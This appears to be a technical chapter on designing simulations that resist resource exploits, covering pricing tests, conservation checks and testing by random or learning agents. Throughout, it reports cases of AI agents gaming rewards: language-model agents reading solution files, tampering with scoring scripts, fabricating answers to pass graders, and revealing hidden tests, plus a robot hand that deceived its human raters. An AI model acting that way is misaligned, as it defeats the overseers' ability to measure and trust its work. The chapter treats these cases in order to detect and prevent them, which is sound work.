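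In further runs on a single map, increasing the number of agents led them to explore more of the map, while increasing the number of groups led them to spread into different regions. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) repeats these findings, but notes that they come from an earlier version of the game with different maps and no progression system for agents. Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", because the world has to offer something worth learning. They did not run a version with free food and water, so they tested how competition changes the effect of scarcity, not whether the food and water requirements were necessary.

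Scarcer resources do not always make agents more capable. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* describes evolving agents that sometimes learned to travel inland, collect the biomass they needed to reproduce, and return to the water. When the researchers varied how much of the land started with biomass, richer worlds produced this behaviour more consistently and had fewer extinctions. The maximum population averaged 1,608 in the poorest worlds that survived and 5,353 in the richest. The researchers attribute the result to larger populations producing more mutations, which gives them more chances to discover the behaviour.

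World size also mattered when the total resources were the same. With compasses, agents learned the trips inland in all four large worlds. In 64 small worlds with the same total area and number of starting agents, the behaviour was unreliable and many populations died out. Without compasses, every population in this comparison went extinct and none learned the trips, so the compass is a good example of information that a skill requires.

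Nobody tested actions that used no water or energy. The water use probably mattered for the return trip, since an agent that needed no water could have stayed on land. If so, the need for water created the problem that agents had to solve, and abundant food gave evolution enough attempts to solve it. A designer might therefore keep an action's resource requirement but make the resource easier to find.

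The same study offers some evidence that a strong power can encourage skill. An attack normally killed every agent in a small square in front of the attacker. When the researchers halved its damage, agents attacked less often, killed fewer victims per attack, and spent more time moving and eating. The researchers conclude that these agents became less skilful at attacking. But a healthy agent could now survive one hit, so kills per attack would have fallen even if the attackers had aimed just as well. The drop in attack frequency is better evidence that selection for attacking had weakened.

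### A power that led to restraint

In a group, even a real gain in skill can lower everyone's score. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which 12 agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game restarts. Each agent keeps all the apples it picks, but the whole group loses the future growth.

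At first the agents wandered at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. As they learned to find and pick apples efficiently, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as they had when wandering at random. Anyone judging them by their scores alone would have thought they had become worse at harvesting, when they had become better. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, so the problem came from sharing the apples.

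Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing it used no apples, but aiming took time that an agent could have spent collecting them. In the main experiment, every agent had the beam. Once apples became scarce, agents learned to use it, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

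Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the 12 agents. That agent drove the others out of part of the map and collected more apples than they did. It also generally kept the apples in its territory growing, while the others stripped the rest of the map. This counts against the claim that a privilege leads only to exploitation. With competitors kept out, any apple the agent left would still be there later, so it benefited from restraint. Part of its higher score still came from having the beam, and the 11 agents it excluded had less room to harvest. A fair test of its harvesting skill would place it and one of the others on separate, identical maps, each alone and without the beam.

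### The ability to find an exploit

Discovering a shortcut can require ability. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game and feigned success by hallucinating its goal. An agent is unlikely to stumble on this often, because it has to find a way to hallucinate and learn to link the hallucination with reward. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and exploits, so an algorithm that is better at finding one will probably be better at finding the other.

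But the ability may belong to the learning algorithm rather than the agent it produces. Once the trick has been learned in training, the finished agent only has to repeat it. If the designer froze the policy and disabled the hallucination trick, the agent would probably keep looking for hallucinations even though they no longer brought any reward.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is different because the model found more than one kind of flaw while working on individual tasks. Getting a submission to reveal hidden tests takes knowledge of software, even though the model used that knowledge to avoid the work the task was meant to measure. A tester could measure the ability to find flaws separately by planting new ones in tasks and counting how many the model finds. The tester would still have to repair the tasks to learn whether the model can do the intended work.

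## Building the accounts into the environment

Designers can prevent many free-power shortcuts before any agent starts training. Their success depends largely on where in the program they collect a cost and whether the amounts they choose allow a profitable loop. The ore game, in which agents build soldiers for 10 ore and scrap them for a refund, is small enough to work through by hand.

### Refusing an action or penalising it

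Suppose an agent with no ore orders a soldier. The environment can reject the order and change nothing, or it can supply the soldier and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. With a penalty, the accounts don't balance, because the soldier exists but no ore was spent on it. The agent will also keep placing such orders whenever a soldier is worth more to it than the penalty takes away.

Raising the penalty can discourage agents that are still learning. Say a soldier is worth 20 points of reward. An agent that knows it has no ore will still order one unless the penalty P is above 20. A novice that can't yet tell whether it has enough ore, and has it only one time in ten, earns an average of 20 − 0.9P points per order. If P is above about 22, the novice does best never to order a soldier. Only a penalty between 20 and about 22 stops orders without ore while leaving the novice a reason to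 order, and that range shifts because a soldier's value changes from battle to battle.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that good penalties become harder to find with each added rule. Their agents had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90 percent of the time. They also had to stay off forbidden terrain, and avoid running out of energy, 99 percent of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty sizes for each rule. With the marker rule alone, every size produced an agent that obeyed, and many of these agents also navigated well. With the terrain rule added, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and navigated well. With all three rules, none of 343 did. A finer search might have found a good combination, but it would have required even more training runs.

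Their remedy was to let the learning algorithm set the penalties, raising a rule's penalty while the agent breaks the rule too often and lowering it once the agent complies. This works for preferences such as watching a marker, where there is no action for the environment to block. It is less suited to resource costs because it only limits how often agents break a rule, so an agent might still be allowed one free soldier in every hundred.

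However, an environment that only refuses invalid actions can be hard to learn in. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. Most possible orders were invalid, usually because they addressed a square where the agent had no unit. When the game ignored these orders, agents on the three larger maps earned at most 1 point a game. Penalising invalid orders didn't help. On the two middle-sized maps, the penalised agents learned to stop giving invalid orders but still didn't learn to harvest.

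Huang and Ontañón then masked most of the invalid orders, removing them from the agents' options in advance, and agents earned 40 points a game on all four maps. A designer can use a mask to hide purchases an agent lacks the resources for, but the environment still has to block them. The agents trained with the mask had not learned the rules behind it. When the researchers removed it after training, scores fell to between 17 and 34 points, and on three of the maps agents gave more than 100 invalid orders a game.

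### Paying and receiving in one step

Refusal works only if nothing can come between the check and the payment. Suppose a program collects all the orders for one step and handles them like this:

```
for each order:
    if ore[agent] >= 10:
        approve the order

for each approved order:
    ore[agent] = max(0, ore[agent] - 10)
    soldiers[agent] = soldiers[agent] + 1
```

An agent with 10 ore orders two soldiers at 10 ore each. Both orders pass the balance check because the agent hasn't paid for either yet. The first payment takes its ore to 0, and the second should take it to −10, but the program resets negative balances to 0, so the agent gets two soldiers for the price of one. Even if scrapping a soldier refunds only 8 ore, the agent can scrap both for 16 ore and make a profit of 6.

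The repair is to check, charge and deliver before looking at the next order:

```
for each order:
    if ore[agent] >= 10:
        ore[agent] = ore[agent] - 10
        soldiers[agent] = soldiers[agent] + 1
```

The second order now fails. If several processes handle orders at the same time, they also need a lock or a database transaction to make each order all-or-nothing, as transfers between Ultima Online's servers should have been. Stopping the program when a balance goes negative also helps, because rounding the balance up to zero hides the error.

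The basic rule of Petri nets, a modelling method from 1962, prevents events from using resources that aren't available. Murata (1989) explains in *Petri Nets* that a net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which are events that use and produce tokens. A transition can happen only if every place it draws on holds enough tokens, and it removes its inputs and adds its outputs in a single step. If two transitions need the same token, either can happen but not both.

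Some versions of these nets include delays and reserve an event's tokens until the event finishes. A simulation in which building a soldier takes time can do the same. It moves 10 ore into a reserved stock when construction starts, so the agent can't spend that ore on something else. If the agent cancels, it gets back exactly the reserved amount.

### Charging for the effect

If the designer charges resources only for the "build" command, soldiers added any other way are free. A safer design lets only one function add soldiers to the world, and every call to that function must name a source. A starting army then draws on a named initial stock, and a captured soldier must be removed from its former owner's army.

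It is easy to leave a simulation's default behavior out of the energy accounts. When PolyWorld's population fell below a set minimum, the program created organisms itself. Some were random, some were offspring of the fittest organisms so far, and occasionally it brought back the best one ever. These organisms had no parents in the world to supply their starting energy, so the accounts need a separate entry for their creation. Creating them helped get a world started, and Yaeger counted a run as successful only once births had made this unnecessary.

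Refunds need a record of what the agent paid. If a sale cuts the price of a soldier to 7 ore while the refund stays at 8, an agent can profit by buying soldiers during the sale and scrapping them. The program can prevent this by storing the payment with each soldier and refunding a share of it.

When the effect is labour, the designer has to control who supplies it. In the StarCraft battles, a rule that soldiers anywhere on the map accept orders only from the learners would have kept the game's own AI from taking over.

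### Keeping balances out of reach

Keeping balances in code, as in the example of Ana's bicycle, works only if agents and referee models have no permission to change those balances. Some programming languages help enforce this. *Resources* (2020) describes Move, a language for handling digital money and other assets. Move's rules prevent programs from copying an asset or losing it by accident, and only the module that defines an asset can create or destroy it. *MoveScanner* (2025) describes how Move programs also use assets as permission tokens, so only code holding a particular token can perform a privileged operation.

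A text-based world could use permissions in the same way. Suppose the referee model has permission to hand out coins from a fund of 500 but not to create new ones. If it writes that an agent finds a purse of 50 coins, the code takes the money out of the fund. Once the fund is empty, the code blocks further payments.

These protections don't check whether the amounts are right. A language like Move wouldn't stop a scrapping function from returning 12 ore for a soldier that took 10 to build, because the module that defines ore is allowed to create it.

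### The pricing test

To check the amounts, the designer lists each action's net change in every resource. For the ore game, with a refund of R, the table looks like this:

| Action | Ore in the ground | Ore in hand | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Build | 0 | −10 | +1 |
| Scrap | 0 | +R | −1 |

The designer then looks for positive prices at which no action makes a profit. Such prices exist if and only if no mix of actions increases any stock without reducing another.

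Suppose that no action may increase total value, and that ore is worth 1 both in the ground and in hand, so digging breaks even. Building turns 10 ore into a soldier, so a soldier can be worth at most 10. Scrapping a soldier refunds R ore, so a soldier must be worth at least R. With a refund of 8, any value from 8 to 10 works. With a refund of 12, a soldier would have to be worth at least 12 and at most 10, which is impossible. Changing the value of ore doesn't help, because both limits scale with it. At this refund, an agent gains 2 ore each time it builds a soldier and scraps it.

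It is easy to prove that both can't be true at once. Let a_ij be the change in resource j when an agent takes action i once, and let p_j be the resource's price. If no action makes a profit, then for every action i

p_1·a_i1 + p_2·a_i2 + … + p_n·a_in ≤ 0

so no action increases the total value of everything in the world. A series of actions can't increase it either, because the change it makes is the sum of the changes made by its steps. But a mix that yielded something for nothing would leave more of one resource and no less of any other. Since every price is above zero, the total value would have to rise, which is a contradiction. Potential-based bonuses are safe for a similar reason, with the value of the agents' holdings playing the part of the potential.

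The prices also limit what agents can accumulate. Suppose the game starts with 100 ore in the ground and 10 in hand, and the refund is 8. If a soldier is worth 10, the world's total value starts at 110 and can never rise, so there can never be more than 11 soldiers.

Proving that a profitable mix must exist whenever suitable prices don't is harder. The proof relies on linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Each such problem has a dual, a second problem whose unknowns act as prices on the first problem's constraints. Murata proves the result for Petri nets with a closely related theorem, Farkas's lemma. He calls a net structurally bounded if no stock can grow without limit, whatever finite stocks it starts with. A net is structurally bounded exactly when positive whole-number prices exist at which no transition makes a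 profit.

A failed test can identify a loop that no agent could start, because the profitable mix may need more starting stock than any agent has.

The pricing test is more lenient than strict conservation, which requires every action to leave the total value unchanged. *Structural Liveness of Conservative Petri Nets* (2025) restates the result that every net with this property is structurally bounded. The ore game with a refund of 8 lacks the property because scrapping a soldier destroys ore, but it is still bounded.

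For a world with hundreds of actions, software can search for the prices. *PSAMM*, a program for checking models of cell chemistry, does a similar search for masses, trying to assign a positive mass to as many compounds as possible. The compounds left without one help locate the error. In the ore game with a refund of 12, a search for prices would find no positive price for ore in hand or soldiers, but ore in the ground could still have one.

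### Apples that grow back

Natural growth needs an extra column for a limited stock that growth uses up. Without it, the row for growth adds an apple and subtracts nothing, so apples can't have a positive value and the test always fails. If at most three apples grow per step and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the designer can start the world with 3,000 units of "growth" and have each new apple use one. The test then shows whether agents can get more out of the world than this supply allows.

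Limiting the number of apples at any one time doesn't stop agents from gaining free energy. Murata represents such a limit by adding a second stock for empty spaces, so that growing an apple fills a space and eating it frees one. Each cycle leaves the space empty again and the agent with more energy, so it still creates energy from nothing. PolyWorld capped the number of food items, but only the food's growth rate limited the supply of energy over time.

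### Free energy in simulated cells

Biologists have applied this kind of test to hundreds of metabolic models. Each model lists the chemical reactions a cell can perform and how much of each substance they use and produce. Software then chooses the reaction rates that make the simulated cell grow fastest. If the reactions contain a free loop, the software will usually exploit it, as a very good learning algorithm would.

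In *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017) tested 350 models from three databases. They cut off all nutrients, added reactions that drained 15 forms of stored energy, and calculated how fast each drain could run. Any rate above zero meant the model was producing energy from nothing.

| Database | How people built the models | Models with free energy |
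|---|---|---|
| ModelSEED | Automatically | 185 of 195 |
| MetaNetX | Collected from various sources | 50 of 76 |
| BiGG | By hand or semi-automatically | 3 of 79 |

BiGG's count is low partly because of earlier repairs. BiGG includes 54 strain models derived from one model of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the builders of that original model had switched off six reactions to prevent energy loops. When Fritzemeier and colleagues switched these reactions back on, they found two loops, one of which appeared in 46 of the 55 related models.

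A loop in 99 of the ModelSEED models works like the ore game's refund of 12. One reaction consumes a molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, to make a sulphur compound. The reverse reaction returns the ATP and also charges a molecule of GTP, another energy carrier.

The researchers eliminated the loops in 223 models by blocking reactions. This lowered the maximum growth rate in 206 of them, typically by more than 25 percent. Some of that loss may have come from blocking reactions that real cells use, because the software searched for the smallest repair, which isn't always the right one. Its repairs often removed ATP synthase, which cells need for respiration, until the researchers excluded that option.

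In another loop, a transport reaction used up the wrong amount, but the software could only block reactions, not change amounts. Blocking the reaction would be like banning scrapping in the ore game when only the refund is wrong. The test can show which actions form a loop, but the designer has to decide which of them is wrong.

### What the test misses

A table of net changes describes what the designer meant the code to do. A refund of 8 passes the test, but the faulty program that approved two orders at once would still turn 10 ore into 16. Filling in the table by running each action and recording the changes would also miss this bug, unless someone ordered two soldiers together.

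The prices can help catch such bugs while the simulation runs. After every step, the program adds up the value of everything in the world, and the total should never rise. With ore at 1 and soldiers at 9, the double order raises the value of the agent's holdings from 10 to 18, which would expose the bug immediately.

The table also has no dates, so the test can miss loops that depend on timing. If soldiers are sometimes on sale for 7 ore, the test will find the resulting loop only if the table lists buying during the sale as a separate action. When refunds are random, the average is enough to judge long-run profit if agents can't predict the outcome, but if they can wait for a good one, the table should use the best case.

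The table may leave out some effects. For example, if soldiers are priced at 10, a refund of exactly 10 passes the test. An agent could then build a soldier just before a battle, fight, and scrap the soldier for a full refund, using up no resources. The test misses this because the table has no column for battles. If the designer added one, the test would fail until each battle used something up, such as part of the soldier's refund value.

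*Pathway-Consensus Approach to Metabolic Network Reconstruction for Pseudomonas putida KT2440* describes this problem in a model of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. A check for conservation of mass flagged 668 compounds but missed loops that charged energy carriers without an energy source. The loops only turned discharged carriers into charged ones, so neither kind appeared to come from nothing. A table that lists only full and empty batteries has the same weakness, because recharging turns one into the other. The designer also needs a row for using a battery and a column for the work it does. The drains that Fritzemeier and colleagues added serve this purpose.

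The test also fails to detect theft, as does a conservation check, and it can raise false alarms. Fritzemeier and colleagues point out that the two halves of a loop may be possible only under different conditions, so that the whole loop could never run.

### PolyWorld's running balance

Yaeger built a continuous check into PolyWorld. The program plotted a graph of

(food energy in − food energy out) / (food energy in + food energy out)

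This ratio ranges from −1, when energy only leaves, to 1, when energy only enters. In a world that conserves energy, it should settle at 0. Dividing by the sum of inflow and outflow makes large and small worlds comparable. For example, an inflow of 1,050 units and an outflow of 950 give 0.05, and so do an inflow of 105 and an outflow of 95.

PolyWorld plotted three versions of the ratio. The first included the food placed in the world at the start, so it began at 1 and fell towards 0. The second left that food out. It began at 0 and quickly became negative, presumably because organisms were eating the original food, which this version didn't count as energy coming in. It then rose back towards 0. The third covered only the current time step and fluctuated rapidly around the average.

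Long-run totals smooth out these fluctuations, but they respond slowly to a new leak. After a million units have flowed in each direction, an extra 10,000 incoming units would move the ratio by only about 0.005. The current-step version responds at once, but its fluctuations can hide a small leak.

The result also depends on what the program counts. Suppose a similar display tracks all energy in a world where plants supply 100 units per step, free births add 20, and organisms use 120. If the program counts only the plants' energy as coming in, the display settles at −20/220, or about −0.09, which reveals the leak. If it also counts the newborns' energy, the display settles at 0 and the births look legitimate. The display should therefore show each source separately.

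## Finding and patching leaks

The pricing test can miss errors in the code, so a team also has to run the simulation. Random tests should come first, because they take minutes and need no trained agents. Training agents to search for exploits takes hours or days, and watching recordings takes people's time.

### Random play with checked balances

The simplest tester picks actions at random. After each action, a program runs a conservation check and confirms that no balance is negative and that refused orders changed nothing.

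When a check fails, the program saves the actions that led to the failure. It then tries removing each action in turn and leaves out those the failure doesn't need. This gives the team short instructions for reproducing the failure, such as "hold 10 ore and order two soldiers in one step", which it can rerun after every later change. CCP's staff had no such instructions when they closed a report of EVE's starbase fault.

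Random play quickly finds leaks that take only a few steps. EVE's exploit, for example, took little more than starting a reactor and cutting its links. A tester choosing randomly among eight commands hits a particular sequence of three about once in 512 tries, but a particular sequence of ten only about once in a billion, so it would practically never surf on a box. Starting some tests from unusual states, such as an agent already standing on a box, makes longer exploits easier to find.

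A tester that does nothing can also help find leaks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and got full credit.

*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) separates the agents that produce action sequences from the "oracle", a program that checks each run for faults. Its agents rivalled human testers on three small games containing 45 bugs. Writing the oracle can be harder than building the agents. Simple heuristics can catch crashes and stuck characters, according to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), but developers may have to define logical bugs by hand. Resource accounts provide a ready-made oracle for gains that agents make without spending the required resources, but they don't detect strategies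 that use those resources properly and that the designer still dislikes.

### Learning agents as playtesters

A learning agent can find longer exploits because it builds on partial success. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that quickly learned to walk through a wall that lacked collision data. It argues that such agents are good at finding exploits because they don't know how people are meant to play.

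In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used learning agents to test the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained a single forward to score against the goalie. The forward had some of a human player's controls and could act only every fifth frame, so that people could copy what it found.

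Agents trained in the ordinary way kept finding the same two strategies. Of 20 runs, nine ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right. The researchers then trained agents one after another, recording each finished agent's average shooting position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents earned no reward for scoring with an earlier agent's most common type of shot from within two metres of that agent's average position.

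A series of 30 agents took 48 hours on one PC. Nineteen scored often enough to count, including only three of the last 11. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The agents could still use these exploits because the experiment ran on an outdated version of the game. Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many exploits the human testers found in total, so we can't tell what share the agents missed.

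People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers and at first broke their method of recording strategies.

The same approach would work in the ore game. A tester rewarded for collecting ore would probably find the refund loop. The designer would then stop rewarding refunds and train another tester, which might find a different leak.

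A repair may have failed even if a second search finds nothing. Nine of the 20 ordinary runs found the snapshot. If a failed repair left it just as attractive, one new run would miss it 55 percent of the time, and five runs would all miss it about 5 percent of the time. A partial repair is harder to detect. If it made the snapshot slightly worse than the backhand, new runs would settle on the backhand, but players could still use the snapshot.

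Rerunning the old agent can't confirm that the exploit is fixed either, since a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail without closing the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that testers have to repeat the strategy by hand. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) recommends that learning agents complement scripted bots in large commercial games rather than replace them.

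### Alarms and recordings

Some leaks will survive testing and appear during training. An alarm on income can catch them, but it needs to track where the income comes from. In the ore game, any income above an expert's 3 ore a step should stop the run, which would catch looping with a refund of 20. With a refund of 12, a looper's income could look like that of a gatherer who is improving, so the alarm can tell them apart only by tracking income from refunds.

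Averages can hide an exploit while it spreads. If 9 percent of agents use it to earn 10 percent more than the rest, average income rises by less than 1 percent. An alarm on individual agents or families of related agents is more likely to catch the exploit early.

An agent that uses an exploit can also get the same score as one that doesn't. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), agents could cover dirt instead of removing it. An agent that did this scored 23, as did one that had learned not to. On a separate measure of actual cleaning, the first scored 0 out of a possible 4 and the second scored 2. Only the first agent's action log contained the cover command.

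Someone also has to watch the agents play. In the StarCraft battles, rising rewards had hidden the hand-off to the game's own AI. A team should watch the highest earners, any run in which income jumped, and a random sample of runs. If an exploit occurs in 5 percent of runs, a random sample of 59 recordings has about a 95 percent chance of including it.

Monitoring needs to cover the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs by language-model agents and found reward hacking in 314. The exploits tended to appear partway through, after the agent had done legitimate work, so a scan at the start or a check of the final answer would have missed them.

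Recordings can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people who judged by video whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In a resource simulation, the recording should show each agent's stocks and payments, because a free soldier looks just like one the agent paid for.

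### Planting leaks on purpose

A team that finds no leaks doesn't know whether its simulation is sound or its search is weak. It can test the search by planting leaks. Suppose testers find seven of ten planted leaks and 14 real ones. If real leaks are as easy to find as planted ones, the 14 are about 70 percent of the total, so there were about 20 and six remain. Real leaks are probably harder to find, because nobody designed them to be found, so six is more likely too low than too high.

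In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes to measure how often language-model agents use them. In text games such as Wordle, where a player has a few guesses at a secret word, they gave the agents a simulated file system to explore without using up turns. Because the researchers knew where the loopholes were, a program could detect when agents used them, without anyone judging the agents' behaviour.

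| Planted loophole | What counts as a hack | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 34.8% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
| File that adds text to what the opponent sees | Writing to it | 3.8% |

The first two loopholes were in single-player games and the other two in two-player games. The Wordle bug padded short guesses with letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess revealed the other four. Reading the solution file was also a free-power shortcut, because it gave the agent information that should have taken several guesses to get.

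The rates are the share of three-game series in which an agent hacked at least once, averaged over 12 models. Averaged over all four loopholes, individual models ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

In smaller experiments, most models hacked more often as the games got harder, such as when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Designers should therefore include tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, because an agent that wins easily has less reason to use a leak. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered earlier games, those that hacked once almost always hacked again.

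The rates may include some innocent behaviour, because opening the solution file always counted as a hack even though the standard Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Repeated use of the solution file is better evidence that an agent meant to exploit it.

### Bans and ways out

If agents can understand instructions, a designer can tell them not to use exploits. In Roth and colleagues' games, this reduced hacking in all five models tested but didn't end it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested bans in eight settings. In three of these, where the task couldn't be completed honestly, it also tested giving agents a way to quit.

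In one of the three, agents had a set of tasks to complete, but the file describing one task was empty. The grader checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, so an agent could pass by making up an answer for that task. In the other two, agents had to write code that passed a series of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer.

When agents had permission to skip the task with the empty file, they made up an answer less than 3 percent of the time, except for Grok 4, which did so 7 percent of the time. This permission helped less with the code. Across all three settings, it sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models but made no difference or slightly increased gaming by the others, so designers can't rely on it for every model.

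Bans lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They worked very well in a sales task, where agents could meet a quota by recording invalid sales, but less well with the code.

Each ban named the particular exploit, but designers usually don't know every exploit in advance, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out. A designer who does know of one can often close it. In the sales task, the recording tool could refuse invalid sales. Bans are more useful for behaviour that code can't check.

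Atinafu and Cohen (2026) show in *RewardHackingAgents* that closing a leak can work well. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models and could edit the script that calculated their score. The agents tried to tamper with the scoring in about half of all runs, but no attempt succeeded when the researchers calculated scores with a protected copy of the script.

Stopping a scripted attacker required protecting both the scoring and the test answers. When only the scoring was protected, the attacker could still use the answers during training, and when only the answers were protected, it could still change the scoring. Protecting the scoring added 25 to 31 percent to the typical running time.

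### Searching rules for loopholes

Real regulations have loopholes too. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained only to score well would find them. They built 72 simulated regulatory systems. Thirty-two used real rules with later amendments removed, 20 were new systems with planted loopholes, and 20 retold those systems as stories about invented worlds.

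The model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A referee model matched the plan to actions on a hidden list, worked out the consequences and gave a score. Better plans earned more reward. After each round, the system wrote a rule against every successful loophole, and later plans that broke one of these rules earned nothing.

In the historical systems, the model found 61 percent of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. One of its plans for cheap air travel included buying "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger gets off at a stopover because the longer route has a lower fare, taking only hand luggage, and not linking a frequent-flyer account. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments for that system. In the planted and invented systems, the model found about 52 percent of the loopholes.

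Training accounts for only part of the trained model's 61 percent. The same model without training found 54 percent of the historical loopholes when it wrote as many plans as the trained one. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, finding 61 percent of the loopholes. Memory may also have helped with the historical systems, because the researchers drew them from published accounts of known loopholes.

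The claim that the model found new loopholes should also be treated with caution. About 13 percent of its distinct strategies in the historical systems matched no amendment, but that doesn't show that they would work. In a system based on drug patents, some of the loopholes it found later corresponded to reforms that US legislators have proposed but not passed, so they were plausible but already known.

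Liu and colleagues suggest using such models to test proposed rules before they take effect, with experts checking the results. Finding even half of the loopholes that regulators would later have to close would be valuable. But an empty list would be weak evidence that a rule has no loopholes, because the trained model missed 39 percent of the known historical ones. The model also did poorly at reviewing the loopholes it had found, flagging only 37 percent of them as exploitative.

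Simulation designers have an advantage over regulators here because they can test a suspected loophole in the actual program. Liu and colleagues had to rely on the referee model to interpret each plan, and human reviewers judged about 10 percent of a sample of the model's action labels unreasonable.

### Choosing a patch

When agents have escaped a charge, the team should normally fix the environment rather than the reward. In the ore game, the designer could do this by lowering the refund from 12 ore to 10. Penalising scrapping instead would also punish agents that scrap a soldier for a good reason. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that larger penalties may only delay the exploits. Increasing the penalties up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

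A patch should remove the source of the profit. Suppose the designer notices agents scrapping soldiers as soon as they build them, and requires a ten-step wait before a soldier can be scrapped. An agent with 100 ore can still build ten soldiers in ten steps and scrap them in the same order over the next ten. It makes 20 ore in 20 steps, the same 1 ore per step as before the patch.

When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five systems, many of the automatic patches addressed a loophole's appearance but not its mechanism, and the model wrote plans that followed the new wording while using the same trick. In the airline system, it found 65 loopholes despite 54 added rules.

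After a patch, the team has to decide whether to continue training the same agents or start again. Continuing saves computing time, but agents that have repeated the loop for long enough may rarely try anything else. Starting again discards any legitimate skills they have learned. A compromise is to go back to a copy saved before refunds became a large part of their income.

The team also has to remove anything that reflects the old rules. Some learning algorithms reuse stored experience, which would still show a refund of 12. In self-play, the pool of past opponents may be full of agents that rely on the loop and are now easy to beat. Language-model agents may have saved the trick in their notes or a shared library, as the DeepMind agents did with their false proofs.

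The team then searches again, starting with its saved recipes and the pricing test. It may always find more leaks, since the model in Liu and colleagues' longer runs kept finding loopholes to the end. The team can reasonably stop when repeated searches find no leak that earns more than a novice's honest play, because learners have little reason to adopt one that earns no more than that. It should still list the leaks it leaves open, because a later change can make one profitable, as happened in EVE.

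### What to keep

Patching may remove inventive play, and a team that removed every surprise would get only the behaviour it had already thought of. Box surfing, for example, led the hiders to learn a new defence.

This is a good argument against remedies that discourage experimentation in general. When Liu and colleagues made their model's output less varied in three systems, the share of known loopholes it found fell from 70 to 57 percent, but the change worked by narrowing the exploration that good new ideas also depend on. The argument is weaker against correcting a particular resource charge. For example, after Sims fixed the faulty physics in his simulation, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving.

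A reasonable rule is to keep a surprising strategy if agents spend every resource the design requires, and if skilled agents still do clearly better than unskilled ones when both can use it. The ore loop fails both conditions because it creates ore from nothing and nearly erases the better gatherer's lead. AlphaGo's 37th move meets both. A shot that beats the NHL goalie almost every time meets the first condition but fails the second if any beginner can copy it.

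Whether a shortcut needs patching sometimes depends on what the designer wants to teach. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a language-model agent that had to write a strong program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight. The test ran 100 rounds against each opponent and let programs keep some memory between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, counted which won more often, and used that one for the remaining rounds.

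The study treats this as a loophole and recommends varying the opponents and clearing the memory after each round. But the program used up rounds to learn about its opponent, and adapting to an opponent is a skill. Designers should make the recommended changes if they want one robust strategy, but not if they want adaptable programs.

If a strategy such as box surfing fails the rule but is still interesting, the designer can save a copy of the flawed world for study and train agents in the repaired one.
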